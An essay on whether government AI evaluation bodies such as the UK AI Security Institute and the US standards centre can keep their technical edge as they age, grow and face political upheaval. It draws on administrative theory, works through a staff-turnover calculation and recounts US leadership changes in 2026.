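# Can government AI evaluation bodies keep their technical edge as they age and grow?

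## What the evaluation bodies are and what technical edge means

An AI evaluation body is a government unit that tests advanced AI models and reports on what they can do and how they fail. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, *Our First Year* counted ten such bodies in an international network. It was written by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the director and chief technology officer of the British body, which is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of these units are small, and most are part of a ministry or public agency with ordinary rules on hiring, buying and spending.

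Scholars of public administration have argued for decades about whether expert units slow down and lose their best people as they age and grow. The question is pressing for AI because developers move quickly and know their own models well. If a testing unit falls a year behind the developers, it can tell ministers little beyond what the developers could already have told them.

### How a model gets tested

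A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Before releasing one to the public, a developer such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic may give an evaluation body access to it. The body's staff then test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The UK institute concentrates on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, models that act on their own, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society.

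Ilott and Leung describe how the institute uses a mix of methods, because no single test settles how risky a model is. Automated benchmarks consist of hundreds of questions and give a quick reading of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. Human uplift studies resemble randomised trials. Novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help, and researchers measure whether the help makes them better at it. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year.

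Interpreting a model's failure on a task takes someone who knows the field well, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), already listed as a research problem that evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do.

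An evaluation produces evidence about a model but gives the evaluator no power to approve it. DSIT said the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Some testing also happens after release. The US centre, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

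### Why governments wanted their own testers

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and took most governments by surprise. A year later DSIT gave its new institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and set out why the state needed its own testers. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had commercial reasons to judge their own systems favourably. And some tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons.

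The British effort began as a temporary team. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and in June it made the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair. By September the team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. It brought AI researchers into a government that had very few and started building tests. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT made the institute responsible for evaluating models, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and academics.

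DSIT also said that the institute was not a regulator. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung reported a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, which would have given it "power and independence". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents.

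The American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST (NIST, 2025). In 2026, the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. The centre therefore became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

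### Seven bodies compared

| Body | Founded | Parent and legal form | Staff | Budget | Powers over developers | Employment basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Directorate of DSIT, a department the government broke up in July 2026 | About 250 (March 2026); about 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | Roughly $80 million a year (November 2026); a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | None in statute; voluntary agreements | Civil servants, some through hiring exceptions |
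| US centre (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Research unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Six small teams, none hiring (September 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | None; voluntary agreements | Federal employees, US citizens only; some visiting research associates |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission's digital directorate | More than 125 (2025) | Inside the Commission's budget | Since August 2026: can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | Permanent officials, temporary and contract agents, national secondees |
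| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unit of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry | A few dozen (2025) | Inside the agency's budget | None | Agency employees; secondees from ministries and companies |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | — | S$50 million for the centre (announced 2022) | None | University staff |
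| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Unit of a state-funded research institute, ETRI | About 30 planned (November 2024) | Inside ETRI's budget | None of its own | Research-institute employees |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Office in the federal industry department, working with outside research bodies | — | C$50 million over five years (announced 2024) | None | A small civil service office, government scientists, university researchers on grants |

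Britain's AISI gave its size as "around 250 staff" in a March 2026 job advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. In June it advertised for a director to help lead "approximately 200". People may have left in between, the two figures may treat secondees and contractors differently, or one may be loosely rounded, so they are not reliable evidence that the institute grew or shrank.

The budget figure is also approximate. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The figure of a further £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and it can't be added to the annual budget unless we know how many years it covers.

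The institute's parent department is less certain than a table entry suggests. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported a merger with the business and trade department. *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported that AI strategy was going to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The minister for AI now sits in both departments, as the address on a parliamentary letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), confirms. At the end of November the institute's directors published an open letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on a website whose footer still placed the institute within DSIT.

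Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may demand documents, seek access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other bodies depend on voluntary cooperation, and companies have less reason to cooperate with testers who find nothing useful, so these bodies keep their access partly through their technical edge.

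The employment column matters because the usual complaints about civil service careers apply only to civil servants. The EU AI Office has recruited technical specialists as contract agents, who normally cannot serve in the Commission's own departments for more than six years, so it knows roughly when they will leave. Japan's institute borrows people from ministries and companies, and most eventually return to their employers. Korea's researchers work for ETRI, a research institute outside the civil service, on the institute's terms. Singapore's researchers are university staff with academic careers.

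Canada divides the work among three bodies. A small office in the industry department sets direction, scientists at the National Research Council carry out government projects, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics who stay at their universities. This gives Canada access to people who would never apply for a government job, but ministers have less power to get urgent answers from them.

### Technical edge

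Technical edge means having the speed, talent and technical judgment to find and interpret what developers have missed or not disclosed. This definition is relative to the developers, so a body whose staff are only as able as they were in 2023 has lost some of its edge if the companies' own testers have improved since then.

An evaluation body's speed depends on how long it takes to hire someone, from application to first day of work, and how long it takes to test a model, from the day the developer grants access to the day the body delivers its report. Testing time should be counted from access because the developer decides when to hand the model over, so a late handover doesn't reflect the testers' speed. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A report that took six months would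 therefore describe abilities that anyone could by then download. A six-month hiring process causes a similar problem, since the recruit arrives to test a different generation of models from the one in the job description.

Talent is harder to observe. A reasonable indicator is the share of technical staff whom a leading AI company would hire, which an outsider can estimate from their previous jobs, competing offers and where they go next. The number of departures per year is also useful, but a low number is ambiguous, since staff may stay because the work is good or because nobody else wants them. A body that steadily loses people to frontier companies but replaces them with equally strong hires could be better off than one that nobody leaves. Headcount is a poor substitute for either measure, because a body could double in size while adding mostly policy advisers and administrators. On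 the June 2026 figures, technical staff made up about half of the UK institute.

Two counts indicate a body's judgment: how many problems it found that the developer had missed, and how many of its findings later proved wrong. Both are needed because testers could raise the first by flagging everything, or keep the second low by never committing to a finding. The first count could also fall because companies had improved their own testing. Outsiders can see only part of the record. Ilott and Leung explain that the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Judgment is probably the most important part of technical edge and the one for which good public data are scarcest.

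Improving one of these measures can worsen another. For example, a team can halve its reporting time by running only the automated benchmarks, but it may take months for anyone to notice which problems it no longer finds.

### The rules on hiring, buying and spending

Three sets of government rules bear on speed and talent most directly. Each exists for a good reason, usually to prevent favouritism or waste.

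Government rules limit whom evaluation bodies can hire and what they can pay. The UK civil service appoints people on merit after fair and open competition, which means advertising the post, assessing every applicant against published criteria and keeping records that could justify the decision if someone complained. When AISI sought its director in June 2026, candidates had to submit a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then faced a "fireside chat", a take-home task, a staff engagement exercise and a panel interview, with criminal record and security checks before appointment. Nationality rules narrow the field further, and the US centre hires only American citizens. Each grade has a pay band, and a manager cannot simply match an outside offer above it. The director's band ran from £100,000 to £162,500. Governments allow exceptions to both hiring and pay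 rules, and AISI has used them.

Public procurement covers everything a body buys, including cloud computing, software, specialist contractors and laboratory work. For purchases above a set value, officials must normally describe what they need, publish a notice, invite bids, score them against stated criteria and give losing bidders a chance to challenge the result. Frameworks, which are lists of suppliers who have already competed for a place, shorten the process for common purchases. They help less when a body wants to buy from a small firm that has built an unusual test, or wants a tool that did not exist when officials drew up the list.

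Government budgets also restrict when an evaluation body can spend money and whose approval it needs. In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' spending limits for several years at a time, Parliament approves the money annually, and a department can usually carry over only limited sums from one financial year to the next. Large or unusual spending needs a written business case and sometimes the Treasury's consent, even when the money is already in the budget. In the United States, Congress appropriates money each year. When it misses the deadline, agencies usually run on stopgap funding at about the previous year's level and cannot start new projects. Computing power is especially hard to budget for because a single new model can change how much an evaluation body needs.

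AISI openly described these constraints in its March 2026 advert. The successful candidate would handle Treasury processes and central personnel rules in the morning and talk to research engineers about deploying AI in the afternoon. The duties included obtaining buildings, computing power and software approvals, and the institute wanted someone who would "personally unblock a stuck procurement". This shows that the rules take up senior people's time, but not that they take up more of it than in 2023, which a claim of decline would require.

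### Age, size and politics

A body's technical edge can slip for reasons that have little to do with one another, and they tend to arrive together.

Age means time since founding. As a body ages, its founders leave, the sense of urgency fades, and each mistake leads to a new check. If age causes a body to lose its technical edge, the decline should be gradual, continue under governments of different parties, and appear even in a body that stays the same size.

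Size affects an organisation differently from age. Two hundred people need managers, committees and written procedures to settle questions that ten people could settle in conversation. A large body also spends more, which attracts more attention from finance officials. Decline caused by size should follow growth, so it could affect an organisation only two years old. Splitting the body into smaller teams might reverse it.

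Political change includes elections, new ministers, reorganisations and shifts in what a government wants to hear. Its effects tend to be sudden and traceable to a specific date. They can also be expensive, even when no one means to harm the unit. Huxiu cites Institute for Government figures that put the upfront cost of a new or merged British department at about £15 million, with much larger losses in productivity, and notes that an earlier business department took two years to work normally after it was reorganised.

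These causes are hard to separate, as the UK institute's experience in 2026 shows. By the time it turned three in November, it had grown from a taskforce to an organisation of 200 or more people and had lost its parent department in July. Its chief technology officer had also given up the full-time post at the end of September, because of what the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described as personal circumstances, which are a fourth kind of cause. If the institute's reports took longer that autumn, the delay would fit any of these explanations.

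Comparing the British and American bodies helps a little because they are the same age, so age alone cannot explain a difference between them. Their budgets differ by a factor of about eight, and their political histories have diverged. By autumn 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials were about to move to the White House. Both bodies describe themselves as startups within government, AISI on its home page and the American centre in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so their self-descriptions don't distinguish them.

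One cause can also trigger another. After an election, a new department may bring new finance and personnel officials who never agreed to the unit's special arrangements and see no reason to renew them. The unit then comes under the department's normal rules, a process called absorption. To staff, this would feel like bureaucracy growing gradually as the unit ages, even though the election started it. The best way to identify the original cause is to find out when the rules changed and what happened just before.

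## The case that decline comes with age and size

The pessimistic view is that an evaluation body will lose its technical edge even with steady political support. The general version of this claim, which political scientists call the life-cycle theory, is that agencies start out energetic and flexible and become cautious and rigid as they age. The theory took shape in the United States in the 1950s, when scholars were trying to explain why commissions that Congress had created to control railways, airlines and broadcasters so often ended up protecting those industries.

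### Bernstein's four stages

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He divided a commission's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

During gestation, before the commission exists, reformers organise against some abuse and may take twenty years or more to win a statute. By then the law is usually a vague compromise, and the industry may have changed. In its youth the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces companies that know the business better and employ better lawyers. Meanwhile the reformers conclude that they have won and turn to other causes, so only the industry still pays close attention.

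Bernstein called a commission's maturity "the process of devitalization". Officials become managers rather than crusaders, rely on precedent, and come to value good relations with the companies they deal with every day. Meanwhile, cases pile up. In old age, officials care more about following procedure than about results, legislators see little reason to provide more money, and the commission and the industry both want to leave things as they are. A scandal or an emergency may then start the cycle again. Bernstein acknowledged that the stages vary in length and that a commission may skip one.

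Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, summarise Bernstein's account as a theory that agencies become rigid as they age. In Bernstein's own telling, though, decline begins when the reformers lose interest, and the passage of time does little by itself. If the public stayed worried about AI, that decline might be delayed for a long time.

Most AI evaluation bodies don't regulate anyone, so Bernstein's account applies most directly to the EU AI Office. But part of it may fit bodies that rely on voluntary cooperation even better than it fitted the old commissions. A railway commission could demand a company's records, whereas the UK institute needs developers' goodwill to see a model before release. Its staff therefore have a reason to avoid offending companies from the start, not just once the institute matures.

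Bassein and Schulman (1985), in *Modelling the growth (and decline) of federal agencies and programs*, complain that the theory gives no durations for its stages and no measurable signs for recognising them. They also find that people use it circularly, as when an analyst sees an agency favouring an industry, infers that the industry has captured it, and concludes that the agency must be old. Some agencies' histories don't fit the theory. The Atomic Energy Commission looked captured from the start, while the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission became vigorous again when they were already old. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, likewise argues that a captured agency can recover when voters start to care about its work.

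Six years after the book, Bernstein wrote in *The Regulatory Process* that the whole field was short of empirical research. He listed the superior expertise of commissions among its untested assumptions. His stages are best read as a generalisation from a handful of American commissions, and they provide little basis for estimating how long a technical unit could maintain its expertise.

### Who joins, who leaves and who stays

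The economist Anthony Downs offered a mechanism inside the organisation, which Bernstein's account lacks. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he started from the motives of individual officials, whom he sorted into five types.

- Climbers want power, income and prestige, and will change jobs to get them.
- Conservers want security and convenience, so they resist change that could cost them what they have.
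- Zealots are devoted to a narrow policy or idea. In a testing body this might be the researcher who thinks one kind of dangerous ability matters more than all the others and raises it at every meeting.
- Advocates are loyal to a whole organisation and fight for its interests against outsiders.
- Statesmen are loyal to society as a whole.

Zealots often start a new bureau, because few other people would take the trouble. If it survives, it grows quickly, which creates senior posts that attract climbers. A bureau in this phase is also exciting to work in, and it draws talented people who could easily work elsewhere.

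At some point growth slows. The problem may seem less urgent, rival agencies may claim some of the bureau's territory, or the bureau may find it harder to match its impressive early results. Promotions then become scarce. The people the bureau hired during the boom are close in age, hold most of the good posts, and will not retire for decades. Climbers with attractive outside offers leave first. Many of the rest become conservers, because they have little left to gain and something to lose. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of student notes on the book, lists an official's chance of achieving their goals as one of three influences on which type they become, along with temperament and the demands of the post.

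The economist Arnold Kling recognised the pattern at Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company where he worked. In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, he recalls joining while the company was growing fast and full of climbers. He was a zealot for credit scoring and eventually left to start a business. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a large organisation can lose someone with a good technical idea without anyone deciding to remove them.

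Downs summarised the argument as a law of increasing conservatism, under which organisations tend to become more conservative as they get older, unless they go through very rapid growth or internal turnover. Rapid growth counters the tendency because it keeps promotions coming, and turnover does so because it opens up senior posts and brings in people with no attachment to the old ways.

This process should be faster in AI testing. Downs's climbers left for other agencies or ordinary firms, while a good model tester can leave at any point in a career for a developer that may pay several times a civil service salary. But such offers also weaken one step of the argument. Someone who has one has little reason to stay and become a conserver, so the unit may lose its specialists without accumulating a block of cautious ones.

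Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, described Downs's five types as an attempt at a richer model of officials that allows for a variety of personal goals. With that variety, an analyst can fit the labels to almost any behaviour after the fact, for instance by calling a climber who stays put a conserver. But personnel records could be used to test Downs's claim that when growth slows, the people with the best outside options leave first.

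### How rules and layers accumulate

Downs explains that bureaus accumulate rules by learning from the mistakes they make over the years. Officials write down what they learned so that their successors don't repeat the same mistakes. Each rule helps officials handle the situation that prompted it, but as rules accumulate, officials focus more on compliance and less on the purpose of their work. Change also becomes harder, because altering one procedure now means altering several others.

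Downs (1964) wrote in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that ageing bureaus "learn to be more efficient", and listed their growing rules and inertia in the same sentence. His claim is therefore that they get better at what they have done before and slower to take up anything new. A four-year-old testing team might run its standard cyber tests faster and with fewer errors, yet be late to notice that those tests no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. That trade would be tolerable for most public services, but it is a bad one for a body whose edge depends on keeping up with developers.

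Size brings a different problem, according to Downs. Officials distort information a little when they pass it upwards, and the distortions tend to add up with each layer of management, so the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He also expected bureaus to choose policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially under time pressure. An evaluation report could be distorted in the same way. A researcher writes that a model failed a task, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools. A manager leaves out the possible explanation, and the minister reads that the model lacks the ability.

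Downs counts an organisation as a bureau only if its top officials know fewer than half of its members personally. The American centre, with six small teams, is probably too small to qualify, although the Commerce Department, which houses it, certainly does. The UK institute, with 200 or more people, is a borderline case.

Later scholars added two mechanisms that don't depend on the personalities of officials. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike, whether or not this makes them work better. They gave three reasons:

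- An organisation adopts the forms demanded by whoever controls its money or legal standing.
- When its managers are unsure what works, they copy organisations that look successful.
- Professionals with the same training bring the same ideas about proper practice to each new employer.

An evaluation body faces all of these pressures. Its parent department controls the budget and expects the usual risk registers and business cases. Nobody knows what an ideal AI testing unit looks like, so a new head of operations has good reason to copy the department's existing template. The finance and personnel specialists a growing unit needs will mostly have trained elsewhere in government. Copying could also help, since testers from AI companies or academic laboratories bring those places' habits with them. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, a unit will come to resemble the organisations it depends on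 and recruits from, which need not be government departments.

Rules can also create a need for more rules. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) examines this process by following Stanford University's written rules over nearly a century. A new rule settles one question but raises others, such as who is covered, who may grant an exception and what happens when it conflicts with an older rule. For example, if a testing body requires a second person to approve any experiment on a dangerous ability, someone must then define "dangerous", appoint a deputy for when the approver is away, and decide whether a small change to an approved experiment needs fresh approval. At Stanford, however, as rules accumulated in an area, the university added new ones more slowly, apparently because the existing rules already covered most of the problems that came up. Because AI changes quickly,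 a testing body may keep facing new problems for longer than a university does.

### How a special permission disappears

Most evaluation bodies began with some freedom from ordinary rules, and they lose it when they are absorbed into the wider bureaucracy. The following hypothetical sequence applies Downs's ideas to a British testing unit.

1. **The department grants a permission.** The unit is new, the minister wants results within months, and ordinary recruitment would take too long. Officials let it appoint twenty researchers through hiring exceptions, which allow the civil service to appoint people without fair and open competition, usually for a fixed period.

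2. **The permission comes up for renewal.** Two years later someone must write a case for extending it. The people who negotiated the original deal have left, and the minister has other worries. The case is also harder to make than it was at the start. The unit has filled its posts, so a finance official can reasonably ask why it still needs special treatment. If it had failed to fill them, the same official could ask whether the special treatment worked.

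3. **Auditors and other units object.** An auditor who samples the personnel files finds appointments with no advertisement and no scoring of rival candidates. The auditor is right to report this, since favouritism would leave exactly the same gap in the files. Meanwhile a data science team elsewhere in the department finds that the unit's researchers earn far more for similar work, and asks for the same terms.

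4. **The dispute moves up the hierarchy.** Downs proposed that unrestrained conflict at one level of a hierarchy shifts power to the level above. Here the department's senior officials must settle it. They can extend the exception to everybody, which would be costly, or defend a privilege for one small unit year after year. One rule for all is the easiest answer to justify.

5. **The standard rule returns.** This may happen gradually. Downs also observed that attempts to control a complex organisation tend to generate another one, and the department might create a panel to review each exceptional appointment. If the panel meets monthly and wants a written case for each candidate, the exception survives on paper but saves little time. The unit's managers stop applying for it, and a later review abolishes it for lack of use.

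Nobody in this sequence wants to weaken the unit, and most of the decisions are defensible on their own. That makes absorption hard to prevent, because the unit's defenders have to win every renewal and a single loss is enough to defeat them. The sequence also depends on assumptions that need not hold. A permission with no expiry date would remove the second step, and a unit with its own legal power to hire would not need the department's agreement.

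### A worked example of staff mix

A unit can lose expertise even when the rules don't change, if its specialists leave more often than other staff.

Suppose a unit of 100 people starts with 70 technical specialists and 30 generalists, such as policy advisers and administrators. Each year 30 per cent of the specialists and 10 per cent of the generalists leave. The unit replaces everyone who leaves, and 70 per cent of the new hires are specialists, the same share as at the start.

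In the first year, 21 specialists and 3 generalists leave, and the unit hires 24 people to replace them. Seventy per cent of the new hires (16.8) are specialists, so the number of specialists falls from 70 to about 66.

For any later year, let S be the number of specialists at the start. The unit keeps 0.7S of them and loses 0.3S + 0.1(100 − S) people in total, which simplifies to 0.2S + 10. Specialists fill 70 per cent of those vacancies, so next year's number is:

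0.7S + 0.7(0.2S + 10) = 0.84S + 7

The number of specialists stops changing when S = 0.84S + 7, which gives S = 43.75, or about 44. The number falls gradually, to about 59 after three years and 55 after five, and the gap to 44 halves roughly every four years.

A manager could miss this because 70 per cent of the unit's hires each year are specialists, the share it needs across the whole staff. That share is too low for the vacancies, because most of the people who leave are specialists. To keep 70 specialists, the unit must replace all 21 who leave, so 21 of its 24 hires, or 87.5 per cent, must be specialists. Alternatively, it could keep hiring at 70 per cent and cut specialist departures to 10 per cent a year, the same rate as for generalists. Then 7 specialists and 3 generalists would leave, and 7 of the 10 new hires would be specialists.

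| Specialists leaving each year | Specialist share of new hires | Specialists once the mix settles |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 44 |
| 15% | 70% | 61 |
| 10% | 70% | 70 |
| 30% | 80% | 57 |
| 30% | 87.5% | 70 |
| 20% | 82% | 70 |

Either change works on its own, and so do smaller versions of both together, but halving specialist departures without changing recruitment does not get the unit back to 70. Recovery also takes time. If the unit had fallen to 44, five years of hiring at 87.5 per cent would raise it to only about 57, and five years of lower departures would raise it to about 55.

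The example's weakest assumption is that specialists are interchangeable. If the best ones leave first, as Downs expected, the unit's judgment would decline faster than its number of specialists. But judgment could improve even as that number falls if the unit replaces departing staff with people who know the newest models better. About half of the UK institute's staff were technical in June 2026, but without comparable earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether that share has been falling.

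### Reasons to doubt that decline is inevitable

A testing body needs some of the protections that rules provide. Open competition makes it harder for founders to hire their friends, and purchasing rules make it harder to give a contract to a former employer. Both are real risks in a field where a small number of people know one another and move between government and a few companies. Written procedures also help when a developer disputes a finding, because the testers can show what they did. In *The Limits of Organizational Change*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed the shared benefits of stability first among the reasons organisations fail to change. He argued that people cannot cooperate without regular habits, so working together always involves some resistance to change. A unit that has more rules now than it had in 2023 may have had too few then.

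Experience can improve judgment too. Someone who has watched several models fail a task because of badly designed tools will suspect the tools the next time a model fails. Knowledge of how tests mislead people probably lasts much longer than knowledge of a particular model, which goes out of date quickly. In the example above, specialists stay a little over three years on average, and at any time about three in ten are in their first year. Such a unit might have trouble remembering what went wrong two years ago.

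The pessimistic case contains a tension over staff turnover. Downs counted internal turnover among the things that keep an organisation from becoming conservative, while the staff-mix example treats departures as the source of the loss. Both can be right, because turnover could keep a body from becoming conservative and still erode its technical edge if too few of the replacements are specialists.

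The most direct objection is that Downs made an exception for rapid growth. His law does not predict that an organisation as young and fast-growing as the UK institute should already be conservative, so the institute's good work so far is not evidence against him. Growth also hides the staffing problem. With the same departure and hiring rates as in the example, a unit that doubled in size every year would settle at about 66 per cent specialists, and one that grew by 20 per cent a year would settle at about 58 per cent. The share would fall towards 44 per cent only once growth stopped.

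The American centre is just as old but was advertising no vacancies in September 2026, so growth gives it no such protection. The reported moves of senior officials to the White House would bring in new people only if the centre could fill their posts. The EU AI Office's temporary contracts build in turnover, so it will have to keep finding new specialists whether or not it grows.

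## The case that politics matters more than age

Age cannot explain why the American centre has had more trouble than the UK institute, since their governments announced both in the same month. Politics is one alternative explanation. On this view, an expert unit can lose its technical edge at any age, because a new government can replace its leader, stop its reports or ignore its findings, and its experts then leave. Such losses should hit young units at least as hard as old ones, which the life-cycle theory does not predict.

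### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The institute remained, but without the administration that had backed it. In early February, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure.

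Two weeks later, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The reported cuts targeted people on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), the institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

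The institute escaped the cuts, at least at first. In March, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited this to objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. So a technical edge may give some political protection. But the threat did not fit the life-cycle theory, because the institute was exposed by being young. An older unit would have had more staff with full job protection.

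When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the work largely continued. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave the centre seventeen tasks, by NIST's count. The change of government had put the unit at risk, but within six months the new administration had found uses for it.

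### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him.

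In early May the centre was still expanding its access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

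On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked two White House officials in a 26 June letter to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that its public comparisons of American and Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones.

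The pause did not stop every report. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and later that month it published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK institute. Both reports covered foreign models, so the government may have stopped only reports that could embarrass or inconvenience American companies. It may also have eased the order after complaints like Budd's.

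Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that the centre still had none.

On 13 August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick asking for specific reasons, by 1 September, for the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web page and the block on reports. Khanna treated both departures as dismissals by the White House, which conflicts with the department's account of Fall's departure.

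The second renaming, which introduced the term "super intelligence", followed in the autumn. By 30 September the careers page listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. That date is weak evidence of when recruitment stopped, because NIST updated its general *Super intelligence* page on the same day and may only have been changing the terminology across its website.

The report that three senior officials would move to the White House came in October. Reuters added that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the report is right, the White House has had a role in running the centre since about the time Burns was removed.

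These events clearly damaged the centre's leadership and its public voice, but the evidence that they damaged its technical edge is weaker. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out and a month after the order to pause reports, which is quick for a small team. In the same month, Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. ABC News has since mentioned departures, without saying how many people left or what their jobs were.

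### What the hiring tools could do

The centre had better recruitment tools than most government units. One is direct-hire authority, a federal power to fill shortage occupations without the usual scoring of applicants against one another or the usual preference for military veterans. NIST used it to advertise for the Frontier Assessment team, which works with developers on tests before release, and managers could appoint any qualified applicant. NIST also has its own system of performance-related pay.

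The second tool is an office in downtown San Francisco, close to the leading developers, for people who would not move to Washington. The centre can also host visiting researchers. Its Applied Systems team takes part in the National Academies' research associateship programme, which has two application rounds a year.

These measures make it easier to join but give people very little reason to stay. Under the same job notice, the centre could extend an appointment for up to four years. A recruit might also have to serve a one-year trial, after which employment would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Officials could consider the agency's needs and interests as well as the person's work. A unit that relies heavily on such appointments will have many people on trial at any moment, and the administration targeted people with short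 service in 2025.

The San Francisco office has a similar drawback. It lets people who live near the developers take a government job, but they can later join a developer without moving.

Recruitment was also a worry before the upheavals of 2026. In March slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) asked how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The loss of Burns came a month later, so it cannot explain this problem, but low pay or the fright of 2025 might.

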